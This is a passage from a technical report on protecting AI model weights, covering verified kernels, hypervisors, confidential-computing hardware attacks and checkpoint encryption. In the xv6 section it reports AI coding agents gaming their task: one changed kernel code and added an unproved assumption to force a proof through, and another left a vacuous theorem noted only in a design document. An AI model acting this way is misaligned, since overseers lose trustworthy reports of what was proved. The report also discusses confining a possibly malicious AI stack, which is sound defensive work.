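A driver proof is only as accurate as its model of the device. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so he derives verified models from the hardware design files of an open RISC-V chip instead. Nobody outside NVIDIA could do this for its GPUs, which is another reason to confine the GPU driver rather than verify it.

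Work on LionsOS has so far focused on embedded devices such as controllers and payment terminals. Zhu describes seL4's use on large servers as underexplored and is building a system called Carrels that can start, stop and move server programs while it runs. A server that always loads the same model wouldn't need much of this flexibility.

### The xv6 proof

A proof from MIT avoids several of seL4's assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, including a file system and a disk driver. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled program, running on a formal model of an eight-core RISC-V computer. The model includes interrupts, a disk that accesses memory directly, and power cuts at any moment.

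| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Verified |
| Direct memory access | Outside the proof | Verified for one disk controller |
| Compiler | Removed from the trusted code on two processor types | Not trusted |
| Confidentiality between programs | Proved, except for timing | Not proved |
| Processor types | Arm, RISC-V and x86-64 | RISC-V |

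The proof handles multiple cores by tracking which code owns each piece of memory. Suppose two cores both add 1 to a counter that holds 5. Without a lock, both might read 5 and write 6, and one addition would be lost. With a lock, a core that acquires it also receives ownership of the counter, written

$$\text{count} \mapsto v,$$

which means that the counter holds the value $v$ and no other core may access it. The core changes the value to $v+1$ and returns ownership when it releases the lock. The proof of the addition can then ignore every other core. A general theorem combines these local proofs into one about the whole machine, whatever order the cores and devices act in. The same method transfers ownership of a buffer to the disk and back.

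The main theorem about xv6 limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types the command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of a few listed errors, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it prints anything. The theorem also establishes that an unverified program can't corrupt the kernel. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't prove noninterference, so the result doesn't show that one program's secrets stay hidden from another. A kernel whose own records are all correct can still give one program a page that contains another's old data. xv6 therefore couldn't replace seL4 in the reference design, although its methods might help fill the gaps in seL4's proofs.

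AI agents running Claude Code wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The two researchers typed 6,058 instructions, half of them 13 words or shorter. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines, of which about 725,000 concern the kernel. That is 109 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with 24 for seL4. The extra length matters less than it would for a human team, because nobody has to read the proofs.

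The researchers still had to design the overall argument. The agents were poor at inventing abstractions and at deciding which code should own what. When they worked on the file system, they reasoned about individual disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. One agent couldn't prove a buggy function correct. It didn't notice the bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around the problem.

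In another case, the theorem about surviving a power cut was empty because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished. Rocq couldn't have caught the mistake, because the proof was valid.

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One kernel bug let a core run leftover instructions from an earlier program after loading a new one. Another was in the boot code, which worked on the emulator the developers used but not on hardware that followed the RISC-V specification. seL4's proofs would not cover a similar mistake in its own boot code.

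The hardware model needed correction too. In the official RISC-V model, one core could accidentally restore access to a page just after another core had revoked it. The researchers also ran 77 tests comparing their model of the whole computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. For example, the model's disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's sometimes reordered them, so they had to change the model and repair the driver's proof. A similar proof for an AI server would need an equally detailed model of its network cards and IOMMU, and probably of its GPUs.

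## Verified hypervisors on cloud servers

Adopting a kernel such as seL4 means moving existing software onto it. Cloud companies already have hypervisors that start virtual machines, move them between servers and manage their resources, and their customers depend on these functions. Proving all the code in such a hypervisor correct is impractical. Li, Li and colleagues report in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021) that KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, has more than 2 million lines of code. At seL4's rate of about 770 lines per person-year, a proof would take about 2,600 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to size.

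Most of those lines don't control which virtual machine can read which memory. Engineers can therefore put a small layer beneath the hypervisor, give it sole control of the hardware that separates virtual machines, and verify only that layer. The old hypervisor keeps its features but can no longer read the virtual machines' memory. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the idea to the separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a component that enforces boundaries and leaves decisions about resources to other software.

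Some companies still prefer to start from a new kernel. NOVA, from the security company BlueRock, combines a microkernel and a hypervisor and can run several unmodified operating systems at once. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that NOVA now controls the IOMMU on AMD servers, which seL4's verified configurations don't cover. But NOVA is still experimental and its proofs are in a separate branch of the code, so an adopter would have to check which release the proofs cover. A cloud company would also have to rebuild its management software around NOVA.

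### Who writes the translation tables

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched its Nitro System in 2017. The system moved storage and networking onto separate cards, added a security chip and left a small hypervisor on the main processor. That hypervisor still mixed device drivers and business logic with the code that separated customers from one another, and AWS hadn't designed it for verification.

In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component written in Rust that runs beneath the hypervisor. The engine is always on, and customers could use it from June 2026, when AWS released its first servers with Graviton5, a 192-core Arm processor (AWS, *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available*, 2026).

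The Nitro Isolation Engine's power comes mainly from controlling translation tables. A virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, and the processor looks each one up in a table to find the real address. If the table has no entry for a page (a small fixed-size block of memory), the virtual machine can't reach that page. Whoever writes the tables therefore decides what each virtual machine can read. The Nitro Hypervisor now has to request every table change from the engine. According to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine also controls access to the virtual machines' processor registers and devices.

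SeKVM, which Li and colleagues built at Columbia University, divides KVM in much the same way. A small core called KCore has the highest privilege. The rest of KVM, together with a full copy of Linux, becomes an untrusted part called KServ. When a virtual machine needs a new page, the two parts handle it as follows:

1. The virtual machine uses an address that its table doesn't contain. The processor stops it and passes control to KCore.
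2. KCore calls KServ, which chooses a page and proposes it.
3. KCore checks its own record of who owns each page. It refuses the proposal if the page belongs to KCore or another virtual machine, or if a device assigned to KServ or another virtual machine can access it.
4. KCore removes the page from KServ's table, so KServ can no longer read it.
5. KCore adds the page to the virtual machine's table, and the virtual machine continues.

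When the virtual machine gives the page back, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can use it again. A malicious KServ could halt the virtual machine by withholding memory, but it couldn't read the weights inside.

On an AWS server, the Nitro Hypervisor sends requests to the engine, which checks them and carries them out. The engine also erases a guest's memory before anyone reuses it. For each request the proof covers, AWS shows that the engine finishes and changes only what the specification allows. AWS also proves that operations on one virtual machine can't alter another's private data, and that this data stays confidential apart from declassified releases.

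### A table that is wrong for an instant

Checking only the final contents of a page table can miss a leak. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that locks a table, writes an entry pointing to the wrong page, immediately replaces it with the right one and unlocks the table. The lock stops other parts of KCore from accessing the table, but the processor's translation hardware does not check software locks. If the wrong page holds another customer's data, a second core running the same virtual machine can read that data before the entry is replaced.

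| Moment | Correct function | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Old entry | Old entry |
| During the change | Old or new entry | Another customer's page |
| After the change | New entry | New entry |

An ordinary refinement proof can accept both functions, because they start and end with the same tables. According to Li and colleagues, earlier methods, including the one used to verify the CertiKOS kernel, would have accepted both. Their method lists every value that another core could observe while the function runs and rejects code that exposes a value missing from the specification. The correct function exposes only the old entry and the new one, so the rest of the proof can treat it as a single step.

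Li and colleagues found bugs in their first version of KCore, most of them only when they tried to prove noninterference, because the code matched an insecure specification.

### What AWS has proved

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust called μRust ("micro Rust"). μRust leaves out features that make programs harder to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, which selects the function to call only while the program is running. The team defined the meaning of μRust in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL so that it could state theorems about the engine's code.

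The team wrote each function's specification, or contract, in separation logic, which, as in the xv6 proof, tracks the ownership of memory. Software then works backwards through the function to find the weakest condition that guarantees an acceptable result. For the expression $x + y$, the condition is that the sum fits in the available bits. The proof must show that the contract's starting condition implies the weakest condition for the function.

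Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends the engine a request to be switched on. Because the processor is already running, the engine must return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. The formal version of this requirement is much longer, partly because it has to record all the checks the engine has already made.

To prove confidentiality and integrity, the team wrote a simpler specification in which each request to the engine is a single step, and linked it to the contracts by refinement. As the SeKVM example shows, treating a request as one step needs care when other cores can see the intermediate states. Amazon Science left its explanation of how AWS handles concurrent code for a later article. Because the processor has 192 cores, an outside reviewer should make concurrency one of their first questions.

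Mulligan reports that AWS verified the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores using Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, and Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against specifications. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also describes Amazon's use of Verus on key components of the engine. Using different tools saves work, but someone has to check that the properties proved in one match the assumptions made in another.

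AWS reported about 260,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs in December 2025. The total had reached about 330,000 when Chong, Dockins and colleagues described the project at a 2026 theorem-proving conference. These lines include the specifications and a model of the Graviton5 processor as well as proof steps. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, an ordinary laptop could check 250,000 of them in half an hour. Rechecking the proof after a change is therefore quick, although people may have to repair it first.

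The 2026 paper also describes a narrower result than the announcement did. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but Chong and colleagues say the proof covers the core requests for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of failed instructions and memory accesses. It doesn't yet cover the virtual interrupt controller, which passes device signals to guests, or PCI device management.

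The second gap matters most for model weights, because GPUs are PCI devices. A mistake in that code could expose the weights by letting the wrong device read a guest's memory, even if the verified parts of the engine were correct.

### What outsiders can check

The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS generated runnable code from the formal specifications and used it to test whether the real system conforms to them. These tests can expose a bad assumption but can't prove that every assumption is right.

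Timing and other side channels need a separate defence. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes limiting how much critical hardware different customers share. This helps protect against another customer on the same server, but a developer who rents the entire server may still run trusted and untrusted software together on it.

AWS goes further in its product description, promising "mathematical certainty" that customers' workloads are isolated from each other and from AWS operators. The proof doesn't support a claim that strong, because its coverage is unfinished and the compiler is unverified.

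Outsiders can inspect AutoCorrode, the open-source library that AWS built for these proofs, and read a white paper on the engine. AWS staff also prepared a tutorial for PLDI, a programming-language conference, with exercises based on examples from the project. But a reviewer needs the engine's full source code and proofs to confirm the central theorem. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect both.

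In 2023 the security company NCC Group examined the design of Nitro's administrative interfaces and found nothing that undermined AWS's security claims, but that review doesn't fill this gap because the isolation engine didn't exist yet.

### What SeKVM cost

KCore has about 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, plus a cryptographic library that other researchers had already verified. The proof took two person-years, or about 1,900 lines of code per person-year, more than twice seL4's rate. This comparison somewhat overstates SeKVM's advantage, because its team could build on methods from CertiKOS. The researchers divided KCore into 34 layers, so that each proof could use the simple specification of the layer below instead of that layer's code.

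Li and colleagues report that real applications ran only modestly slower than on unmodified KVM. Virtual machines could still run ordinary operating systems on several cores and use devices directly.

| | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted software above it | KVM and Linux | Nitro Hypervisor |
| Language | C and assembly | Restricted Rust |
| Main proof assistant | Coq, now called Rocq | Isabelle/HOL |
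| Control of devices | IOMMU requests verified | PCI device management not yet verified |
| Compiler | Trusted | Trusted |
| Use | Research system, 2021 | Commercial servers since June 2026 |

SeKVM is technically closer to what an AI server needs because its proof covers the IOMMU, but it is a five-year-old research system for Arm processors. A laboratory that adopted it would have to maintain both the code and the proof, while AWS's customers can use the engine without verifying anything themselves.

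SeKVM's proof excludes side channels and assumes that the system starts in a good state, with its keys already in secure storage. The proof therefore does not cover an administrator who could tamper with the machine before it first started.

### What a developer would gain

AWS doesn't appear to have announced the engine on any server with AI accelerators. After the general-purpose machines, it released memory-optimised ones (AWS, *Amazon EC2 R9g and R9gd memory optimized instances are now available*, 2026) and compute-optimised ones (AWS, *Amazon EC2 C9g and C9gd instances are now available in Asia Pacific*, 2026). These could run a key server or handle encrypted files, but a frontier model would still run on a machine without the engine.

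AWS already makes a similar promise for its GPU machines, stating that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access data that customers send to a GPU or accelerator (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024). This promise rests on Nitro's hardware design and the absence of remote logins. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) adds that AWS's service terms also restrict operator access. These protections may be good, but nobody has published a proof of them for the GPU machines.

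If AWS extended the engine to those machines, an intruder or rogue employee who took over the Nitro Hypervisor could no longer use it to read the weights directly. But AWS also designs the processor, writes the engine and distributes its updates, so it could replace the engine with a modified version. A developer who regards AWS itself as a possible attacker needs protection that AWS doesn't control, which enclaves enforced by another company's processor aim to provide.

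A hypervisor can't stop the developer's own administrators from copying the weights if they have legitimate access to the virtual machine. The developer can address this by building a system image that nobody can log in to and tying key release to attestation, as in the reference design. A DEV Community summary of an AWS talk describes such a service, introduced in 2025, for machines with GPUs and other accelerators. This approach works only if no single administrator can approve a new image or change the rules for releasing the key.

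A newer AWS service, Nitro Sandboxes, gives each container its own small virtual machine and can make key release depend on attestation. It can't give a sandbox direct access to a GPU (InfoQ, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM*, 2026), so it might suit the smaller trusted programs but not the AI stack.

Neither system is designed to confine a malicious AI stack. SeKVM lets a virtual machine share its pages with KServ at any time, and the proof assumes that virtual machines don't reveal their own secrets. A compromised stack could share the pages that hold the weights, and KServ could send them over the network. AWS's theorem also permits specified releases from a guest. Allowing such releases suits cloud customers, who expect to send their data wherever they like. To use either system as the isolation kernel in the reference design, engineers would have to restrict the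 stack's sharing to the egress gate's buffer. They would also have to close smaller routes, such as the register contents that SeKVM passes to KServ when a guest operates a virtual device. They would then have to prove the stricter property.

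## Enclave firmware, GPUs and the hardware below the proof

A developer who relies on SeKVM or the Nitro Isolation Engine has to trust a small program that the server's owner installed. A confidential virtual machine removes that need. The host's hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and decides when it runs, but the processor stops the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine's memory. But the developer then has to trust the processor, the GPU and the firmware on both, and very little of that hardware and firmware has a published proof.

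### How a confidential virtual machine gets the key

The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own encryption key, which the host never receives. Gu and colleagues explain that a unit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

Encryption doesn't help if the host has put its own software inside the machine. Trusted firmware therefore measures the machine as it starts, which means computing a cryptographic hash of everything loaded into its memory. In simplified form,

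$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}, \text{page}_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $m_0$ is a fixed starting value. Changing one byte on any page changes the final measurement, and nobody knows a practical way to find different software with the same one.

For attestation, the processor signs a report that contains the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report can also include a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. If a key server accepts the signature and the measurement, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with this public key, so that only that virtual machine can read it.

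The measurement covers only what the firmware loaded at the start. *SNPGuard* (2024) points out that a confidential virtual machine starts in several stages, as a physical computer does, and that correct attestation requires changes to several parts of the software. If the measured boot code loads a Linux kernel without checking it, the attestation report provides no evidence about that kernel.

Attestation also doesn't establish where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker can redirect the connection to a compromised machine while the client checks evidence from a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none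 prevented this attack. A key server that used such a protocol could send the key to the wrong machine.

### Whose firmware enforces the boundary

AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). All three need trusted firmware to track which virtual machine owns each page of memory, much as KCore does in SeKVM, but run it in different places.

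AMD uses a separate security processor on the chip to set up a table of page owners, which the hardware then checks. Intel's firmware, the TDX module, runs on the main processor in a protected mode and controls the virtual machines' translation tables. Intel also relies on small signed enclaves to produce attestation reports.

Arm splits the work between two programs. According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), the Monitor has the highest privilege and switches the processor between isolated "worlds". The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) manages the memory of confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. *CAEC* (2025) describes the RMM as lightweight firmware that checks each hypervisor request about a realm before carrying it out.

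A dash in the table marks firmware without a dated count.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the main firmware runs | Separate security processor | Main processor, protected mode | Main processor, isolated world |
| Size | — | — | Lightweight; no dated count |
| Source code | Partly published | Published by Intel | Open reference version of the RMM |
| Formal verification | No comparable public proof found | No comparable public proof found | RMM specification and prototype |

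The RMM is the best example of verified enclave firmware. *RealmEye* (2026) summarises earlier work that checked the RMM's specification and a prototype using interactive theorem proving, model checking and tests designed to expose errors in how processor cores interact. This combination is practical, but it gives a weaker guarantee than seL4's chain of proof from specification to code, because tests can't cover every order in which several cores might act.

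Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, added another tool, ESBMC, because relying on one can leave bugs undetected. ESBMC is a model checker, which automatically searches for a run of the code that breaks its specification. It found specification failures in the RMM within a reasonable time. This kind of check needs no handwritten proof, so a manufacturer can repeat it as the firmware changes.

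The proofs don't cover the Monitor, which has more privilege than the RMM. Arm CCA has the best-verified firmware of any platform and protects the processor, but *RealmEye* notes that it doesn't natively cover accelerators. For an AI developer, this is a larger gap than the Monitor, because the model runs mostly on the GPU.

### Taking the weights into a GPU

Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, under SEV-SNP or TDX for example, to configure the GPU and share keys with it.

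| Stage | State of the weights | Newly trusted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine starts | Encrypted in storage | Processor, its firmware and the machine's boot code |
| GPU starts | Encrypted in storage | GPU boot code, security processors and NVIDIA's signing process |
| Key server checks both | Encrypted in storage | Attestation keys, NVIDIA's reference values and the key server |
| Loader decrypts them | Plaintext to software in the virtual machine; encrypted in its memory chips | Loader and Linux |
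| Driver copies them to the GPU | Encrypted with a session key | NVIDIA's driver and CUDA |
| GPU runs the model | Plaintext in GPU memory | GPU firmware, memory-access hardware and the serving engine |

On an H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks NVIDIA's signatures on the GPU System Processor's firmware. The GPU System Processor then establishes a shared secret with NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine, and both sides derive their session keys from it. Software in the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU with 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The software compares these measurements with reference values from an NVIDIA service and uses another NVIDIA service to check whether the GPU's certificates are still valid.

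The driver encrypts data and puts it in a buffer that the host can read, because it can't write plaintext directly into the GPU's protected memory. Hardware on the GPU then decrypts the data into that memory. Each transfer advances a counter used in the encryption, so if the host resends an old message, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it.

Once a GPU computing unit has accessed protected memory, the hardware stops it from accessing unprotected memory. A malicious GPU kernel therefore can't write the weights directly to the host's memory. But it can pass them back to the virtual machine, so the egress gate is still necessary.

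### What outsiders know about the GPU

Gu and colleagues tested what the host can still see and change on an H100 in confidential mode. The GPU's control registers, which the host can normally read, mostly returned zero. But 1,042 of the roughly 4.2 million positions they scanned still returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most registers do. The researchers also decoded 1,588 types of command the driver sends to the GPU System Processor. The contents were encrypted, but most of the metadata wasn't, so a malicious host could follow the sequence of commands and perhaps repeat or reorder some of them.

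None of this exposed any weights, but the researchers couldn't assess the path through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, which an inference engine normally uses to load a model. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, high-level descriptions of confidential mode, and tools for checking attestation. It has said it writes some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. SPARK's tools can prove that a program never reads past the end of an array or overflows a number, and they can prove functional correctness if the programmer supplies a specification. SPARK is a promising choice for firmware that checks signatures, but outsiders can't tell which parts of the closed firmware NVIDIA has verified or what properties it has proved.

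Dependence on the main processor is a separate weakness. The virtual machine holds the session keys and fully controls the GPU's settings, so an attacker who breaks SEV-SNP or TDX doesn't also have to break the GPU. The Ascend-CC design for Huawei accelerators avoids this by having the accelerator decrypt the model itself, so a broken processor enclave wouldn't expose the weights. But the developer then depends more heavily on the accelerator's own firmware and its small copy of Linux.

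### Links between GPUs and between racks

A frontier model needs many GPUs, but Gu and colleagues could test only one, because their server didn't support confidential mode across several. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the newer generation encrypts traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs.

NVLink encryption doesn't protect data that leaves over an ordinary network. In the usual design, a network card is an untrusted device and can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so software has to encrypt the data and put the ciphertext in a shared buffer. Weights moving to another rack would therefore leave the GPU encrypted for the virtual machine, which would decrypt them and re-encrypt them for the network.

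This is a minor problem when a server loads a model once a week, but a bigger one for training, where weights may cross the network at every step. Trusted I/O is meant to let confidential virtual machines work directly with approved devices. That would speed up the transfers but also add the network card's firmware to the trusted computing base.

### seL4 as the guest system

The host still supplies every disk block and network packet that a confidential virtual machine receives, and a Linux guest processes much of this data in drivers with full kernel privilege. A malicious host can look for bugs in those drivers. With seL4 as the guest, a faulty driver can't take over the whole machine.

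*Improving Confidential Computing with seL4* (Weidinger, 2025) describes a first version of seL4 running as an SEV-SNP guest, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. The team changed seL4 to mark encrypted pages correctly and to handle cases where the guest must ask the hypervisor for help. These changes were roughly enough to run a "Hello World" program. The machine booted through OVMF, general-purpose firmware for virtual machines, and the GRUB bootloader. Weidinger warned that such complex boot code gives attackers many places to look for flaws.

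By 2026 the team had replaced both programs with qboot, a minimal bootloader, according to the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts. The team was still adding attestation, which a key server needs to verify that it is communicating with the approved system. Weidinger's suggested uses include key storage and a network gateway, which are similar in scale to the reference design's small trusted programs.

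The existing seL4 proofs don't cover Fraunhofer's changes to the kernel, so the code for SEV-SNP would need its own proof. The team also hasn't reported running Linux and a GPU on top of seL4 under SEV-SNP, which the reference design would require.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Server processors encrypt memory in a way that depends on the key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the data $P$:

$$C = E_K(a, P).$$

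Nothing in this formula changes with time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the connection between processor and memory can then see that a value has repeated. Old ciphertext left in memory also decrypts without an error, so the processor can't detect that the data is out of date. The formula therefore doesn't provide freshness, which the counters do provide on the link to the GPU.

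Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger protection. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel dropped this protection on servers to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Two attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4 memory. Both required someone to install a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, put the cost of that attack's interposer at under 50 euros. Intel acknowledged that both attacks could compromise attestation keys and other assets protected by SGX, its older enclave technology, and that Battering RAM could read and write protected memory.

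Chuang and colleagues then attacked the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000, though earlier work had estimated the equipment would cost about $170,000. They extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine that let them sign false attestation reports. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them run a language-model application without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's check. They recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

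The forged reports endanger even a laboratory with good physical security. An attacker could extract an attestation key from a server they bought themselves, copy the laboratory's encrypted weights from storage, and use a forged report to pass as approved software and get the decryption key from the laboratory's key server. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to a list of specific processors in secure places. A laboratory that owns its servers could keep such a list fairly easily, while a cloud customer would need the provider's help.

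DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness. It uses an interposer that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor goes on using old data. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to install the interposer, which costs under $200 according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker can install the interposer in minutes and doesn't need a bug in the victim's software.

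On TDX, the DDRop researchers read a victim's private memory, switched a virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation. They demonstrated the first two attacks only in TDX's default mode, which lacks an optional integrity protection. The effect on AMD's system was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel and AMD said the same of DDRop. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update.

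That position is reasonable for a cloud company with guarded buildings, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that such sites are harder to attack this way. But the parts for the attack cost less than $1,000, the budget RAND assumes for its weakest attacker. The main obstacle is physical access to the server, and a laboratory defending against bribed technicians or state agents can't assume that everyone with access is honest.

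### Attacks that need no physical access

Other recent attacks need only control of the host's software, a threat confidential virtual machines are meant to withstand. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. AMD lets the host's firmware configure part of the chip's internal network, even though its security model treats that firmware as untrusted. A malicious host could use this to stop the security processor from setting up the table of page owners, while the chip reported success. The host could then read confidential memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates.

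In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a second attack on the same internal network, in which the attacker redirected the security processor's reads and writes to a device they controlled. The start-up checks passed, but the protections were again missing, with the same consequences.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how a flaw in EPYC Milan, an older AMD chip, let software take control of the chip's security processor and extract the secret from which its attestation keys are derived.

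StackWarp and SKYFALL exploit the processor cores themselves. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that a malicious host could interfere with a program inside a confidential virtual machine and recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released microcode updates. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in an AMD processor's cache.

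### Which failures a software proof could have prevented

| Failure | Location of the fault | Could a software proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | Memory encryption hardware | No |
| StackWarp, SKYFALL | Processor cores | No |
| Fabricked, Mior | Security processor's use of a network the host can configure | Perhaps, with an accurate hardware model |
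| EPYC Milan key extraction | Security processor and access to its stored secrets | Perhaps the first step |
| Redirected attested TLS | Protocol | Yes, if the proof included redirection |

No proof about the firmware or the guest could have stopped the memory-bus attacks. In the DDRop attack on TDX, Intel's firmware wrote the correct entries into a translation table, but the memory never stored them. Almost any proof about a program assumes that reading an address returns the last value written there. The signing code that Chuang and colleagues attacked on AMD's system was written so that its timing wouldn't depend on the key, but it still leaked the key through repeated ciphertext. StackWarp and SKYFALL also break the kind of hardware assumption that the seL4 proofs rely on.

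Whether a proof would have caught the attacks on AMD's internal network depends on its hardware model. A proof that assumed the security processor's writes reached memory would have missed both attacks. If the model instead let the host change the routing, the proof would have failed at the step where the firmware sets up the page table, and that failure could have revealed the problem before AMD sold the chip. A proof of EPYC Milan's firmware might have prevented an attacker from running code on the security processor, but it would not have prevented a flaw in the hardware that guards the processor's secrets.

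*TEE Anchor* concludes that fixing the memory-bus attacks that exploit repeated ciphertext requires a new encryption engine inside the processor. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable to anyone who can reach their memory, even if all their software has been verified.

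## Verified cryptography for storing, moving and unlocking weights

Server processors can't detect stale data in encrypted memory, but the loader can check a stored checkpoint more strictly because it reads the file once from start to finish. The ciphers that protect the checkpoint also have more published proofs than any other software the weights depend on.

### Encrypting a one-terabyte checkpoint

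Large files usually get *envelope encryption*, which uses two keys. A random data key, created for one checkpoint, encrypts the weights. A master key then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The master key stays inside a key-management service or a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. The wrapped data key can be stored beside the encrypted weights because it is useless without the master key. To replace the master key, the developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not a terabyte of weights. Replacing the master key doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the data key, because that key still decrypts the weights.

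AES-GCM is a common cipher for the weights. It encrypts a message and adds a 16-byte tag that nobody can compute without the key. Each message needs a nonce, a number used only once per key. AES-GCM can also authenticate extra information, called associated data, without encrypting it. The developer splits the checkpoint into chunks because one AES-GCM message can't exceed about 69 GB, and a loader shouldn't use any of a message until it has checked the tag.

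| Part of a 1 TB checkpoint | Number or size |
|---|---|
| Chunks of 1 MB | 1,000,000 |
| Nonces | 12 bytes each; the loader computes them from the chunk number, so they take no space |
| Tags | 16 bytes each, 16 MB in total |
| Wrapped data key | Under 100 bytes |

For chunk number $i$ with plaintext $P_i$, the ciphertext and tag are

$$(C_i, T_i) = \mathrm{Encrypt}(K,\ N_i,\ A_i,\ P_i), \qquad N_i = i,$$

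where $K$ is the data key and the associated data $A_i$ contains the checkpoint's name, the chunk number and the total number of chunks. Once the key-release component has accepted the loader's attestation, loading the model takes four steps:

1. The key-release component gets the data key unwrapped with the master key and returns it to the loader.
2. For each position in the file, the loader computes the tag that the chunk there should have.
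3. If the tags match, the loader decrypts the chunk and places it in the AI stack's memory. Otherwise it stops.
4. After the last chunk, the loader erases the data key.

### Repeated nonces and misplaced chunks

AES-GCM expands the key and nonce into a long string of random-looking bits, $S$, and combines it with the plaintext by XOR (written $\oplus$), which flips each plaintext bit where $S$ has a 1. If two chunks use the same key and nonce, they get the same $S$, and it cancels out:

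$$C \oplus C' = (P \oplus S) \oplus (P' \oplus S) = P \oplus P'.$$

This would happen if a developer reused a data key for a second checkpoint, because chunk 7 of each would have nonce 7. Anyone with both encrypted files could see which bits of the weights had changed. If the developer had published the earlier version, that person could work out the later one without the key.

A repeated nonce also undermines the tags. Each tag combines a mask that depends on the nonce with a value computed from the ciphertext and a secret $H$, which stays the same until the data key changes. Two tags with the same nonce have the same mask, so XORing them cancels it and leaves an equation in which $H$ is the only unknown. An attacker who solves it can alter chunks and give them valid tags.

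Nonces can also repeat if the counter is too small. The trillion-weight training run described earlier saves 12 TB an hour, or 12 million chunks. If the developer kept one data key and numbered chunks continuously with a 32-bit counter, the counter would return to zero after about 15 days. Using a new data key for each checkpoint avoids the problem.

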